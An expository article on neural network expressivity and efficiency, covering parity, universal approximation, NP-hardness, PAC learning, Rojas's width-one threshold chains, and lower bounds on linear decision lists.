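# Expressivity and efficiency in neural networks: why a classifier can be representable and still costly to evaluate or learn

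## What it means to represent, evaluate and learn a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to every possible input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a digit from 0 to 9 to a scanned image. A neural network is one way to represent such a function. It consists of many units that each do a simple calculation on a list of numbers, and its adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what the network computes. The expressivity of a family of networks is the range of functions they can compute across all settings of the weights. Efficiency concerns how many units a function needs, how long the network takes to produce an answer, and how much data and computing time it takes to find suitable weights. A very expressive family can still be useless for a particular classifier if the network that computes it is too big to build or nobody has a practical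 way to find it.

### Units and networks

The oldest kind of unit is the threshold unit, or perceptron. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and a threshold of 1 outputs 1 on the input (1, 0.5), because the sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. On (1, 2) the sum is 0, so the unit outputs 0. The inputs with $2x_1 - x_2 = 1$ form a straight line, and the unit outputs 1 on that line and everywhere on one side of it. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent. A single threshold unit can therefore separate two classes only if a single line, plane or hyperplane separates them.

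A rectified linear unit (ReLU) also computes a weighted sum, usually with a constant added, but it outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With the weights above and a constant of −1, it outputs 0.5 on (1, 0.5) and 0 on (1, 2). This difference matters for training because a small change to a weight usually changes a positive ReLU output slightly, whereas a threshold unit's output changes only when its sum crosses the threshold.

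In a network, the outputs of some units become inputs to others. A layer is a group of units that can all compute at the same time because none of them needs another's output, and layers before the final output are called "hidden". A skip connection carries the original input, or an early layer's output, directly to a later layer. The size of a network is its number of units, its width is the largest number of units in one layer, and its depth is the number of layers that must run one after another. Weight precision is the number of binary digits needed to write each weight. A weight a million digits long can store a million bits of information, so a network with very few units may still need a lot of memory for its weights.

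### Parity and XOR

The parity of $n$ bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The string 10110 has three ones, so its parity is 1. Flipping any single bit of a string changes its parity. In a common variant, only certain chosen bits count. On two bits, parity is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 on (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 0 on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

No single threshold unit computes XOR. Suppose one did, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $t$. The four points would impose four conditions:

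- (0, 0) gives 0, so $0 < t$
- (1, 0) gives 1, so $w_1 \ge t$
- (0, 1) gives 1, so $w_2 \ge t$
- (1, 1) gives 0, so $w_1 + w_2 < t$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 \ge 2t$. Since $t$ is positive, $2t > t$, which contradicts the last condition. Geometrically, the two inputs on which XOR equals 1 are opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. Parity on more than two bits is also impossible to represent this way, because it reduces to XOR when all but two of the bits are fixed at 0.

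Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The limit applies to a single unit, but a chain of threshold units can compute parity if each unit takes the full input plus the one-bit output of the unit before it.

### The universal approximation theorem

Twenty years after that book, two papers settled what a single hidden layer can represent. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks of the form

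$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + \theta_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden units, $w_j$ and $\theta_j$ are the weights and constant of unit $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight of that unit in the final sum. The activation function $\sigma$ can be any continuous function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right, in effect a threshold unit with a softened edge. The theorem is that for every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube (all lists of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1) and every error $\varepsilon > 0$, some choice of $N$ and the weights makes $|G(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ at every point of the cube. A family with this property is universal.

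Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the same for any non-decreasing $\sigma$ that rises from 0 to 1, including the hard threshold. A ReLU is unbounded, so neither result covers it, but later work does. Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, state the modern form, in which one hidden layer with a continuous activation function is universal exactly when that function is not a polynomial.

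A one-dimensional example shows why something like this should hold. Ten threshold units can approximate $f(x) = x$ between 0 and 1 to within 0.05. One unit is always on and contributes 0.05, and the other nine switch on at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, each adding 0.1. Their sum is a staircase that follows the line. Finer steps give a better fit but require more units.

A continuous network cannot match a classifier exactly, because a classifier's output jumps from one label to another. Cybenko showed that the total volume of the points the network gets wrong can still be made as small as one likes, though this version of the theorem doesn't control where those points lie. His second version, for a single closed region, gives a network that is right everywhere inside the region and everywhere beyond a chosen distance from it, so mistakes can occur only in the thin shell between.

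Cybenko's theorem establishes only that a suitable network exists, and his proof doesn't construct one. He supposes that the sums $G$ fail to come close to some continuous function. Standard results in functional analysis then imply that there is a nonzero weighting of the points of the cube, with positive and negative weights, under which every possible unit averages to zero. He completes the proof by showing that no such weighting exists. Other proofs are constructive, but the theorem itself sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the network's weights. Part of Cybenko's argument multiplies a unit's weights by an ever larger factor, so that the gradual transition of $\sigma$ approaches a sharp step.

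He only guessed at the number of units needed, suggesting that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse of dimensionality. For example, a grid with ten divisions along each axis has 10 cells in one dimension, 100 in two and $10^{20}$ in twenty. A network that handles each cell separately needs at least as many units as there are cells.

An existence theorem can give a much larger network than a function needs, as parity shows. Hornik and colleagues also proved that a hidden layer of $m$ threshold units can match any values on $m$ given points. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so this result gives a network for parity with $2^n$ hidden units, about a million for 20 bits. But $n$ units are enough. Unit $k$ outputs 1 when at least $k$ of the bits are 1, and the network adds the outputs with alternating weights +1, −1, +1 and so on. If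 three bits are 1, the first three units are on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1; if four are, the sum is 0. The general theorem uses more units because it has to cover every function on the $n$-bit strings, including those with no pattern to exploit.

Hornik and colleagues concluded from universality that if a network fails in some application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not determine. This is correct, but the first two causes cover nearly everything that can go wrong.

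### Four separate questions

We can split the problem of representing, evaluating and learning a classifier into four questions. Does any network in the family compute the classifier? How large is the smallest one that does, counting both its units and the precision of its weights? How long does that network take to run on an input? Can an algorithm find it, or one nearly as good, from examples in reasonable time?

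A classifier that is hard to represent is usually also hard to evaluate and learn, since nobody can run or train a network too large to write down. But a classifier can be easy to represent and evaluate and still be hard to learn. For example, a small network can compute parity quickly, yet gradient descent, the usual training method, often fails to find that network.

Evaluating a network takes roughly one multiplication per connection, so a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs takes about a million. On a machine that does one operation at a time, running time is proportional to the number of connections. With enough parallel hardware, all the units in a layer can be computed at once, and running time then depends on the network's depth.

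### Polynomial time, exponential time and NP-hardness

"Reasonable time" has a conventional meaning in computer science. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of size $n$, its number of steps grows no faster than $n^k$ for some fixed $k$. Exponential growth, such as $2^n$, is of another order. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second:

| Input size $n$ | Time for $n^3$ steps | Time for $2^n$ steps |
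|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 millionths of a second | 1 thousandth of a second |
| 50 | about 0.1 thousandths of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

Doubling $n$ multiplies $n^3$ by eight. Adding one to $n$ is enough to double $2^n$, so a faster computer buys very little.

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. It is quick to check a proposed group, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying all the groups.

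Reductions connect such problems. A reduction is a fast procedure for turning any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, 3-SAT reduces to finding a group of mutual friends. The input to 3-SAT is a list of clauses of the form "A or B or C", where each entry is a true-or-false variable or its negation, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The reduction creates one person for each entry of each clause, and makes two people friends if they come from different clauses and their entries do not contradict each other, as "$x$" and "not $x$" would. With $m$ clauses, a group of $m$ mutual friends exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause, because such a group contains one entry from each clause and these entries can all be true together. A fast method for finding groups of friends would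 therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. A proof of NP-hardness therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and NP differ.

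NP-hardness proofs also concern the worst case: an algorithm has to handle every instance, and the difficult ones may be rare in practice. Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that current tools often solve or closely approximate practical instances of two NP-hard problems, satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a list of cities). He treats a proof of NP-hardness as a reason to try other approaches, whereas an older generation took it as permission to give up.

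NP-hardness also does not settle how slow the best algorithm must be. For that, researchers long relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which has now been refuted. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that runs in $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$ times a polynomial, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted the hypothesis, with a proof that an internal Claude model discovered.

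The result doesn't affect NP-hardness, since the new running time is still far above any polynomial. But every lower bound whose proof assumes ETH now needs another argument, though the bound may still be true. The result has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold an input that large.

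### Learning from examples

The standard definition of learning is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. An unknown classifier from a known family labels inputs drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. The learner receives some of these labelled examples and outputs a classifier, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same distribution. This error must be at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, whichever classifier in the family labels the inputs and whatever the distribution. "Approximately" refers to the allowed error $\varepsilon$, and "probably" refers to the confidence parameter $\delta$, which allows for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

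Learning a threshold unit with one input is a simple example. Let the true label be 1 when $x \ge t$, for an unknown $t$, and let the learner set its threshold to the smallest $x$ labelled 1 among its $m$ training examples. The learner then errs only on inputs between $t$ and its own threshold. For the error to exceed $\varepsilon$, all $m$ examples must fall outside an interval just above $t$ that has probability $\varepsilon$, which happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 300$, this bound is just under 0.05, so 300 examples are enough for 99 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence.

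Efficient PAC learning also requires the learner to run in time polynomial in the problem size, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. This matters because a sample can determine the answer before anyone has a fast way to find it. For example, the target might be the parity of an unknown subset of 30 bits, with inputs drawn uniformly at random. There are about a billion possible subsets. Each wrong subset matches the label of a random example with probability 1/2, so 40 examples rule out all the wrong subsets with probability above 99.9 per cent. The learner must still find the correct subset without checking a billion candidates one by one.

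## A chain of single threshold units that separates any two finite classes

The narrowest possible network has one unit in each layer. Raúl Rojas proved that such networks can separate any two finite classes of points if every unit receives the full input as well as the output of the unit before it. He presented the result in "Networks of Width One are Universal Classifiers" (2003) and rewrote the proof in *Deepest Neural Networks* (2017).

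We can call this arrangement a width-one chain. Write $[\ldots]$ for 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Unit $k$ computes

$$b_k = [\,w_k \cdot x + v_k\, b_{k-1} + c_k \ge 0\,],$$

where $x$ is the input, $w_k$ is the list of weights on it, $v_k$ is the weight on the previous unit's output $b_{k-1}$, and $c_k$ is a constant. The first unit has no predecessor, so $b_0 = 0$. The last unit's output is the label. Each unit can look at the whole input again, but a single bit has to carry everything that the earlier units worked out.

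### Testing whether a point is inside a polytope

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A convex polytope is a convex region with flat faces, such as a triangle in the plane or a cube in three dimensions. A point is inside the polytope exactly when it is on the inner side of every face. Rojas assigns one unit to each face. The unit outputs 1, or "fires", if the point is on that face's outer side.

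The chain has to combine the results of all these tests while each unit passes only one bit to the next. Rojas does this with a large weight $S$ on the previous unit's output. If the previous unit outputs 0, the term with $S$ vanishes and the next unit tests its own face. If the previous unit outputs 1, $S$ outweighs the rest of the sum and the next unit fires whatever the input is, as does every unit after it. $S$ is a latch weight, named after the electronic circuit that holds a 1 in this way. It only has to exceed the largest absolute value of the sum that the inputs can produce at any unit, which is always possible for a finite set of points.

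After the last face, the bit is 1 if the point is outside the polytope and 0 if it is inside. An inverter unit then swaps the two values. It ignores $x$, puts a weight of −1 on the incoming bit and has a threshold of −0.5, so it fires only when the bit is 0.

For example, take the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), with all coordinates of the data between −5 and 5. The cuts below lie slightly outside the triangle so that its corners count as inside, and $S$ is 20:

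- $b_1 = [-x_1 - 0.5 \ge 0]$
- $b_2 = [-x_2 - 0.5 + 20\,b_1 \ge 0]$
- $b_3 = [x_1 + x_2 - 4.5 + 20\,b_2 \ge 0]$
- $b_4 = [-b_3 + 0.5 \ge 0]$

At (1, 1) the first three sums are −1.5, −1.5 and −2.5, so none of these units fires and the inverter outputs 1. At (−2, 1) the first sum is 1.5, so the first unit fires. Without the latch, the second and third sums would be −1.5 and −5.5, and those units would stay off. The latch raises the sums to 18.5 and 14.5, so both units fire and the inverter outputs 0.

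### Nested convex hulls

A single polytope is enough if it contains all of one class and none of the other. When no such polytope exists, the usual layered network encloses one class in several separate polytopes and tests them in parallel. A chain has no parallel units, so Rojas uses nested polytopes instead.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. It consists of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Call the two classes blue and yellow. Let $R_1$ be the hull of the blue points, $R_2$ the hull of the yellow points inside $R_1$, $R_3$ the hull of the blue points inside $R_2$, and so on, until a hull contains no points of the other colour.

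Colour a point blue if the innermost region containing it has an odd number, and yellow if that number is even or the point is outside $R_1$. This rule is correct for every point in the data. Every blue point is in $R_1$, and if it is in an even-numbered region $R_k$, it is also in $R_{k+1}$, because $R_{k+1}$ is the hull of all the blue points in $R_k$. The innermost region containing it therefore has an odd number. The same argument works for yellow points with odd and even exchanged.

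Rojas builds the chain starting from the innermost region. With three regions, the first module tests whether the point is in $R_3$, using one unit per face and an inverter. Its output goes, with weight $S$, into the first unit of the module for $R_2$. The face units of that second module then fire if the point is outside $R_2$ or inside $R_3$, so its inverter outputs 1 exactly when the point is in $R_2$ but not in $R_3$. Feeding this bit into the module for $R_1$ removes those points from $R_1$, leaving the blue region.

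Five points on a line show the procedure at work. Let 1, 3 and 5 be blue and 2 and 4 yellow. The hulls are the intervals from 1 to 5 and from 2 to 4, and then the single point 3. Each needs two cuts and an inverter, so the chain has nine units. With the cuts halfway between neighbouring points, and half a unit beyond the two ends, the modules' outputs are:

| Point | Module for $R_3$ | Module for $R_2$ | Module for $R_1$ | Colour |
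|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | blue |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yellow |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | blue |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yellow |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | blue |

The chain also colours every point between these five according to the region it falls in, but the proof covers only the points in the data.

Rojas states without a detailed argument that the procedure ends. The reason is that every hull leaves out some points that the previous one contained. Suppose $R_k$ is a hull of blue points. A corner of $R_k$ is not a weighted average of other points of $R_k$, so each corner must itself be one of the blue points. The next hull, $R_{k+1}$, consists of weighted averages of yellow points in $R_k$. If it contained a corner of $R_k$, that corner would be an average of yellow points, all different from it because no point has both colours. This is impossible for a corner. $R_{k+1}$ therefore contains none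 of the corners of $R_k$, and the number of data points in the hulls falls at every step. With $N$ points there can be at most $N$ hulls. (If a point does appear in both classes, Rojas deletes it or picks one of its labels at random.)

### Why the classes have to be finite

The argument fails for continuous regions, where the two colours can share a border. Suppose a square is divided into four smaller squares and coloured like a chessboard, with the lower left and upper right ones blue. The hull of the blue squares is a hexagon. The yellow area inside it is two triangles, whose hull is a diamond with its corners at the midpoints of the large square's sides. The blue area inside the diamond is another two triangles with the same hull, so every later step produces the same diamond. Kim and Wilde (1992), in *Local Cause of Non-Convergence in a Convex Decomposition Using Convex Hulls*, analysed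 this kind of failure in a method that breaks solid objects down by alternating hulls and subtractions, and remedied it by partitioning the object as part of the procedure.

No width-one chain of any length computes the chessboard exactly, although a chain can correctly label any finite grid of points placed on it. Each unit outputs 1 where its sum over the input is high enough and 0 where the sum is low enough, whatever the previous bit is. Between these two areas, it passes on the previous bit or inverts it. Some unit is the last in the chain to have a fixed output arbitrarily close to the point where the four squares meet. Because its fixed areas have straight edges, this unit gives the same output on at least half of any sufficiently small disc around the point. Later units only pass on or invert that output within the disc, so the whole chain gives one label to at least half of it. But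 every half-disc contains both colours, so the chain mislabels part of the disc.

### A second proof, from layered networks

In *Deep one-gate per layer networks with skip connections are universal classifiers* (2025), Rojas gives another proof that he suggests may be easier to follow. It starts from an ordinary network with two hidden layers. The units in the first layer compute linear cuts. Each unit in the second layer computes the AND of several cuts, which is 1 if the input point is inside the polytope around one cluster of the positive class. The output unit computes the OR of these results, which is 1 if the point is inside any of the polytopes. Such a network exists for any two finite classes, because in the worst case every positive point can have its own polytope. Rojas acknowledges that this would be inefficient, but he only aims to show that the network exists.

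He then replaces each conjunction with a section of the chain. A point is on the inner side of every cut exactly when it is not on the outer side of any. The latch computes whether the point is on the outer side of at least one cut, and the inverter negates the result, so each cluster becomes a module like the triangle test above. If two clusters share a cut, each module gets its own copy of that cut, since the positive side may differ between them.

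Rojas places the modules one after another and describes the result as their disjunction, which is correct only for some ways of connecting them. Suppose the first module's output enters the first cut of the second module with weight $S$, as in the nested construction. A point in the first cluster then makes all the second module's cuts fire, so the inverter outputs 0 and the network computes "in cluster 2 but not in cluster 1". To get a disjunction, the first module's bit has to skip the second module's cuts and go straight to its inverter. If $a$ is the bit from the second module's cuts and $m$ is the bit from the first module, the inverter should compute $[-a + m + 0.5 \ge 0]$, which is 0 only when $a = 1$ and $m = 0$. Each layer still has one unit, but two bits must now be carried forward at once. The 2017 proof is therefore stronger for a strict chain, in which each unit sees only the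 input and the previous unit's bit.

The 2025 proof shows how general the layered form is. Any network that starts with a layer of threshold units computes some Boolean function of those units' outputs, however many layers follow. Every Boolean function is a disjunction of conjunctions, so the network reduces to two hidden layers and then to one unit per layer. This reduction can require exponentially many conjunctions. Parity of $n$ bits, with one cut for each bit, needs $2^{n-1}$, one for each string with an odd number of ones.

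### A chain that computes parity

Nested hulls are no better for parity. A single polytope is enough, because every bit string is a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube and so lies outside the hull of the others. But the polytope must contain all the odd strings and exclude all the even ones, and no cut can exclude more than one even string. Each cut excludes the strings whose weighted sum is above some threshold. Suppose a cut excluded two even strings, $u$ and $v$, where $v$ had at least as high a sum as $u$. Flipping all the bits in which they differ turns $u$ into $v$ without lowering the sum, so at least one of these flips alone does not lower it either. That flip turns $u$ into an odd string that the cut also excludes. The polytope therefore needs $2^{n-1}$ cuts, or 524,288 for 20 bits.

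A chain made specifically for parity needs only $n$ units. For three bits, let $s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, which is a weighted sum of the inputs with every weight equal to 1. The units are:

- $b_1 = [s \ge 1]$
- $b_2 = [-s + 4\,b_1 - 3 \ge 0]$
- $b_3 = [s + 4\,b_2 - 3 \ge 0]$

The second unit fires only if the first has fired and $s$ is at most 1. The third fires if the second has fired or if $s$ is 3. Every possible value of $s$ gives the right answer:

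| $s$ | $b_1$ | Sum in unit 2 | $b_2$ | Sum in unit 3 | $b_3$ (parity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For $n$ bits, the latch weight becomes $n+1$ and the two kinds of unit alternate:

$$b_k = [\,s + (n+1)\,b_{k-1} - k \ge 0\,] \quad \text{for odd } k,$$

$$b_k = [\,-s + (n+1)\,b_{k-1} + k - n - 2 \ge 0\,] \quad \text{for even } k.$$

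If $s$ is less than $k$, unit $k$ passes on the previous bit. If $s$ is at least $k$, it outputs 1 when $k$ is odd and 0 when $k$ is even, regardless of the previous bit. Unit $s$ is therefore the last unit whose output doesn't depend on the previous bit. It outputs the parity of $s$, and the units after it pass this on. If $s$ is 0, all the units pass on the initial 0.

Even this chain is longer than necessary. Stephen Gallant described the same architecture, which he called a "tower", in *Three Constructive Algorithms For Network Learning* (1986), 17 years before Rojas's conference paper. His method trains one unit to label as many examples correctly as possible, freezes its weights, and then trains a new unit that receives the input and the frozen unit's output. Each unit can get more examples right than the one before. For bit strings, this is possible because one cut separates any string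 from all the others, so a new unit can copy its predecessor's output on every string except one and correct a mistake there.

Gallant expected his method to need three units for three-bit parity, but it found a solution with two. Written with bits instead of his values of +1 and −1, the solution is $b_1 = [s \ge 2]$ and $b_2 = [s - 2\,b_1 - 1 \ge 0]$. The first unit detects whether $s$ is at least 2. The second subtracts 2 if it is, then checks whether at least 1 remains. From this he saw that $(n+1)/2$ units, rounded up, are enough for $n$ bits.

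### What the skip connections contribute

All these chains depend on the skip connections that bring $x$ to every unit. Without them, only the first unit receives the input, and it computes a linear cut. Each later unit receives only the previous unit's output bit, which it can copy, invert, or replace with a constant. A chain of any length therefore computes a single linear cut, the complement of one, or a constant, so it cannot compute even XOR.

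ReLU units have the same limit. A ReLU passes on a number instead of a bit, but its output never falls as its weighted sum rises. In a chain without skip connections, the final number either never falls or never rises as the first unit's sum increases, so a threshold at the end either divides the inputs with one cut or gives them all the same label. But Lin and Jegelka (2018) proved in *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* that networks with one ReLU unit per hidden layer become universal approximators when each layer adds its result to a running copy of the input.

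"Width one" thus counts the units that compute something new in each layer, but the connections must still deliver all $n$ input values to every unit. Rojas compares the chain to classifying an image in stages, where every stage receives the whole image but can add only one bit. In the test for a single polytope, this bit is 1 if an earlier stage has rejected the image.

Links from every earlier unit, and not just the previous one, allow much shorter networks. *Solving parity-N problems with feedforward neural networks* (2003), from the same conference as Rojas's original paper, puts the number of hidden units that parity then needs at no more than $\log_2(n+1)$. For seven bits, two hidden units and an output unit are enough:

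- $b_1 = [s \ge 4]$
- $b_2 = [s - 4\,b_1 \ge 2]$
- $b_3 = [s - 4\,b_1 - 2\,b_2 \ge 1]$

These are the binary digits of $s$, from highest to lowest, and the lowest digit is the parity of $s$. The third unit needs both earlier digits to compute the lowest one. For seven bits, Gallant's tower uses four units and the alternating chain uses seven.

Fahlman and Lebiere (1991), in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, used the same kind of links in a training method that adds hidden units one at a time, but their units had smooth outputs instead of hard thresholds. In all 100 runs, the method learned to separate 194 points arranged in two interlocking spirals, using between 12 and 19 hidden units. Later units can build on all the earlier ones, so Fahlman and Lebiere call them "very powerful high-order feature detectors".

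Rojas says explicitly that the layers of his chain do not reach progressively higher levels of abstraction. A unit near the end tests a linear cut of the raw input, as the first one does. He also does not claim that the method is efficient. In 2017 he warned that a new hull can be arbitrarily close to the previous one, so the procedure can advance very slowly, and he offered the construction as a "proof in principle". In 2025 he called the result "primarily of theoretical interest".

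## How long the chain has to be

Rojas proved that a long enough chain exists for any two finite classes, but he did not bound its length. Bounds on the length come from research on linear decision lists, a nearly identical model.

A linear decision list is an ordered list of rules of the form "if this linear test holds, output this label". The first rule whose test holds decides the label. The last rule has no test, so every input gets a label. For example, if $s$ is the number of ones among three bits, this list computes their parity:

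1. If $s \ge 3$, output 1.
2. If $s \ge 2$, output 0.
3. If $s \ge 1$, output 1.
4. Otherwise, output 0.

### From a list to a chain and back

To turn a list into a chain, work through the rules from last to first. Each rule with a test becomes one unit, which outputs the rule's label if the test holds and otherwise passes on the bit $b$ from the unit before. Suppose the test is $\ell(x) \ge 0$, where $\ell(x)$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and let $S$ be a latch weight larger than any value of $|\ell(x)|$ on the data. The unit is then

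$$[\,\ell(x) + S\,b \ge 0\,] \quad \text{if the rule outputs 1},$$

$$[\,-\ell(x) - \epsilon + S\,(b-1) \ge 0\,] \quad \text{if the rule outputs 0}.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ makes the second unit output 0 when $\ell(x)$ is 0. The last rule needs no unit of its own, because its label can replace $b$ in the first unit. A list of $k$ rules therefore becomes a chain of $k-1$ units. The parity list above becomes the alternating chain of three units from the previous section.

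Conversely, a chain of $m$ units can be converted into a list of at most $2m$ rules. Each unit after the first outputs 1 in one area of the input space and 0 in another, whatever the previous bit is. Elsewhere it copies the previous bit, or inverts it if the weight on that bit is negative. The unit therefore becomes two rules, followed by the rules for the earlier units, with their labels swapped if the weight is negative. The first unit has no previous bit, so it becomes one rule plus the final "otherwise".

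Gallant's two units for three-bit parity achieve this full factor of two. His second unit, $[s - 2\,b_1 - 1 \ge 0]$, gives the rules "if $s \ge 3$, output 1" and "if $s < 1$, output 0". His first unit, $[s \ge 2]$, gives "if $s \ge 2$, output 0" and "otherwise, output 1". The labels in the first unit's rules are swapped because the weight on $b_1$ is negative.

### Enough units for any sample

For $N$ labelled points, a chain never needs more than $N-1$ units, whatever the number of dimensions. A direction $u$ gives each point $x$ the number $u \cdot x$. Almost every direction gives $N$ different numbers, because two points tie only if $u$ is perpendicular to the line between them. We can then sort the points by this number and put a cut between each pair of neighbours, which makes $N-1$ cuts. The first rule assigns the top point's label to everything above the highest cut, the next rule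 does the same for the second point, and so on. The list therefore has $N$ rules, and the chain has $N-1$ units. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, reach the same number by arguing that one cut can always separate at least one point from the rest, so $N-1$ cuts can remove the points one at a time.

One unit can replace two rules, so half as many units are enough. If the two ends of the sorted points have different labels, one unit can classify both ends. If they have the same label, one extra unit classifies one end, and after that the ends of the remaining groups always differ. This gives at most $N/2$ units, rounded up. When the points lie on a line and their labels alternate, no shorter chain works, because each rule can classify only one end of the remaining points.

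The five points from the previous section, with 1, 3 and 5 blue and 2 and 4 yellow, therefore need three units instead of the nine that the nested hulls used. With blue as 1, the units are:

- $b_1 = [x \ge 2.5]$
- $b_2 = [-x + 2\,b_1 + 1.5 \ge 0]$
- $b_3 = [x + 5\,b_2 - 4.5 \ge 0]$

In high dimensions, the nested construction can need far more units than the sorted cuts. It needs one unit for every face of every hull. For a fixed number of dimensions $n$, a hull of $N$ points can have on the order of $N^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ faces, where $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ is $n/2$ rounded down. Points on the curve $(t, t^2, \ldots, t^n)$ have a hull with this many faces. If 100 blue points lie on the curve in ten dimensions, their hull has about 61 million faces. With one yellow point added, the sorted cuts need at most 51 units for the 101 points.

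A chain of 30,000 units can therefore memorise any labels on 60,000 different images, however large the images are and even if the labels are random. Because the chain can fit any labels, success on the sample is no evidence that it will label new images correctly. Reed and Marks liken a network that uses a separate unit for each pattern to a look-up table, and note that such a network generalises poorly.

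For a function on all strings of $n$ bits, $N$ is $2^n$, so the general bound is about 500,000 units for 20 bits and more than $10^{29}$ for 100. Some functions need far fewer units. If the label depends only on the number of ones, sorting the strings by that number leaves $n+1$ groups, and about $n/2$ units are enough. But most functions on $n$ bits need exponentially long chains, which can be proved by a counting argument, and researchers have also found specific functions that need them.

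### Functions that need exponentially long chains

In 1997 György Turán and Farrokh Vatan proved an exponential lower bound on the size of linear decision lists for the inner product modulo 2. This function takes two strings of $n$ bits and returns the parity of the number of positions where both have a 1. For 1101 and 1011 there are two such positions, so the value is 0. In *Lower bounds for linear decision lists* (2019), Chattopadhyay, Mahajan and colleagues extended the argument to a class of functions.

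The proof uses a table of the function's values, with a row for every $x$ and a column for every $y$. A rectangle is the set of cells where some chosen rows cross some chosen columns, which need not be next to each other. It is monochromatic if the function has the same value in all its cells. A short list always produces a large monochromatic rectangle, so a function whose table has no such rectangle has no short list.

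A linear test on the two strings has the form $\alpha \cdot x + \beta \cdot y + a > 0$. If we sort the rows by $\alpha \cdot x$ and the columns by $\beta \cdot y$, with the largest values at the top and on the left, a test that holds in one cell also holds in every cell above it and to its left. So if the test holds in the bottom right cell of the block formed by the first fraction $t$ of the rows and the first fraction $t$ of the columns, it holds in the whole block. If it fails there, it fails in every cell below and to the right, which is a rectangle with at least a fraction $1-t$ of the rows and of the columns.

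Suppose that no monochromatic rectangle contains a fraction $t$ of the rows and a fraction $t$ of the columns. The first rule's test cannot hold on a block of that size, because the list would then give the whole block one label. The test therefore fails on a rectangle with at least $1-t$ of the rows and columns. Applying the same argument to the second rule inside this rectangle leaves at least $1-2t$ of the rows and columns. After all $k-1$ tests of a list with $k$ rules, the remaining rectangle has at least $1-(k-1)t$ of the rows and columns, and the last rule gives it a single label. Hence $1-(k-1)t < t$, so $k > 1/t$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state the result in terms of area. If no monochromatic rectangle covers more than a fraction $w$ of the table, every list for the function has at least $1/\sqrt{w}$ rules.

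For the inner product, $w = 2^{-n}$. Suppose a rectangle has the value 0 for every $x$ in a set $X$ and every $y$ in a set $Y$. Strings are independent if none of them is the bitwise XOR of some of the others. Let $a$ be the largest number of independent strings in $X$. Every member of $X$ is an XOR of some of these $a$ strings, so $X$ has at most $2^a$ members. Each of the $a$ strings also halves the number of strings that $Y$ can contain, so $Y$ has at most $2^{n-a}$ members. The rectangle therefore has at most $2^n$ of the table's $2^{2n}$ cells. The same limit applies to rectangles where the value is 1, because XORing every member of $Y$ with one fixed member turns every value into 0. A list therefore needs at least $2^{n/2}$ rules, and a chain needs at least half as many units.

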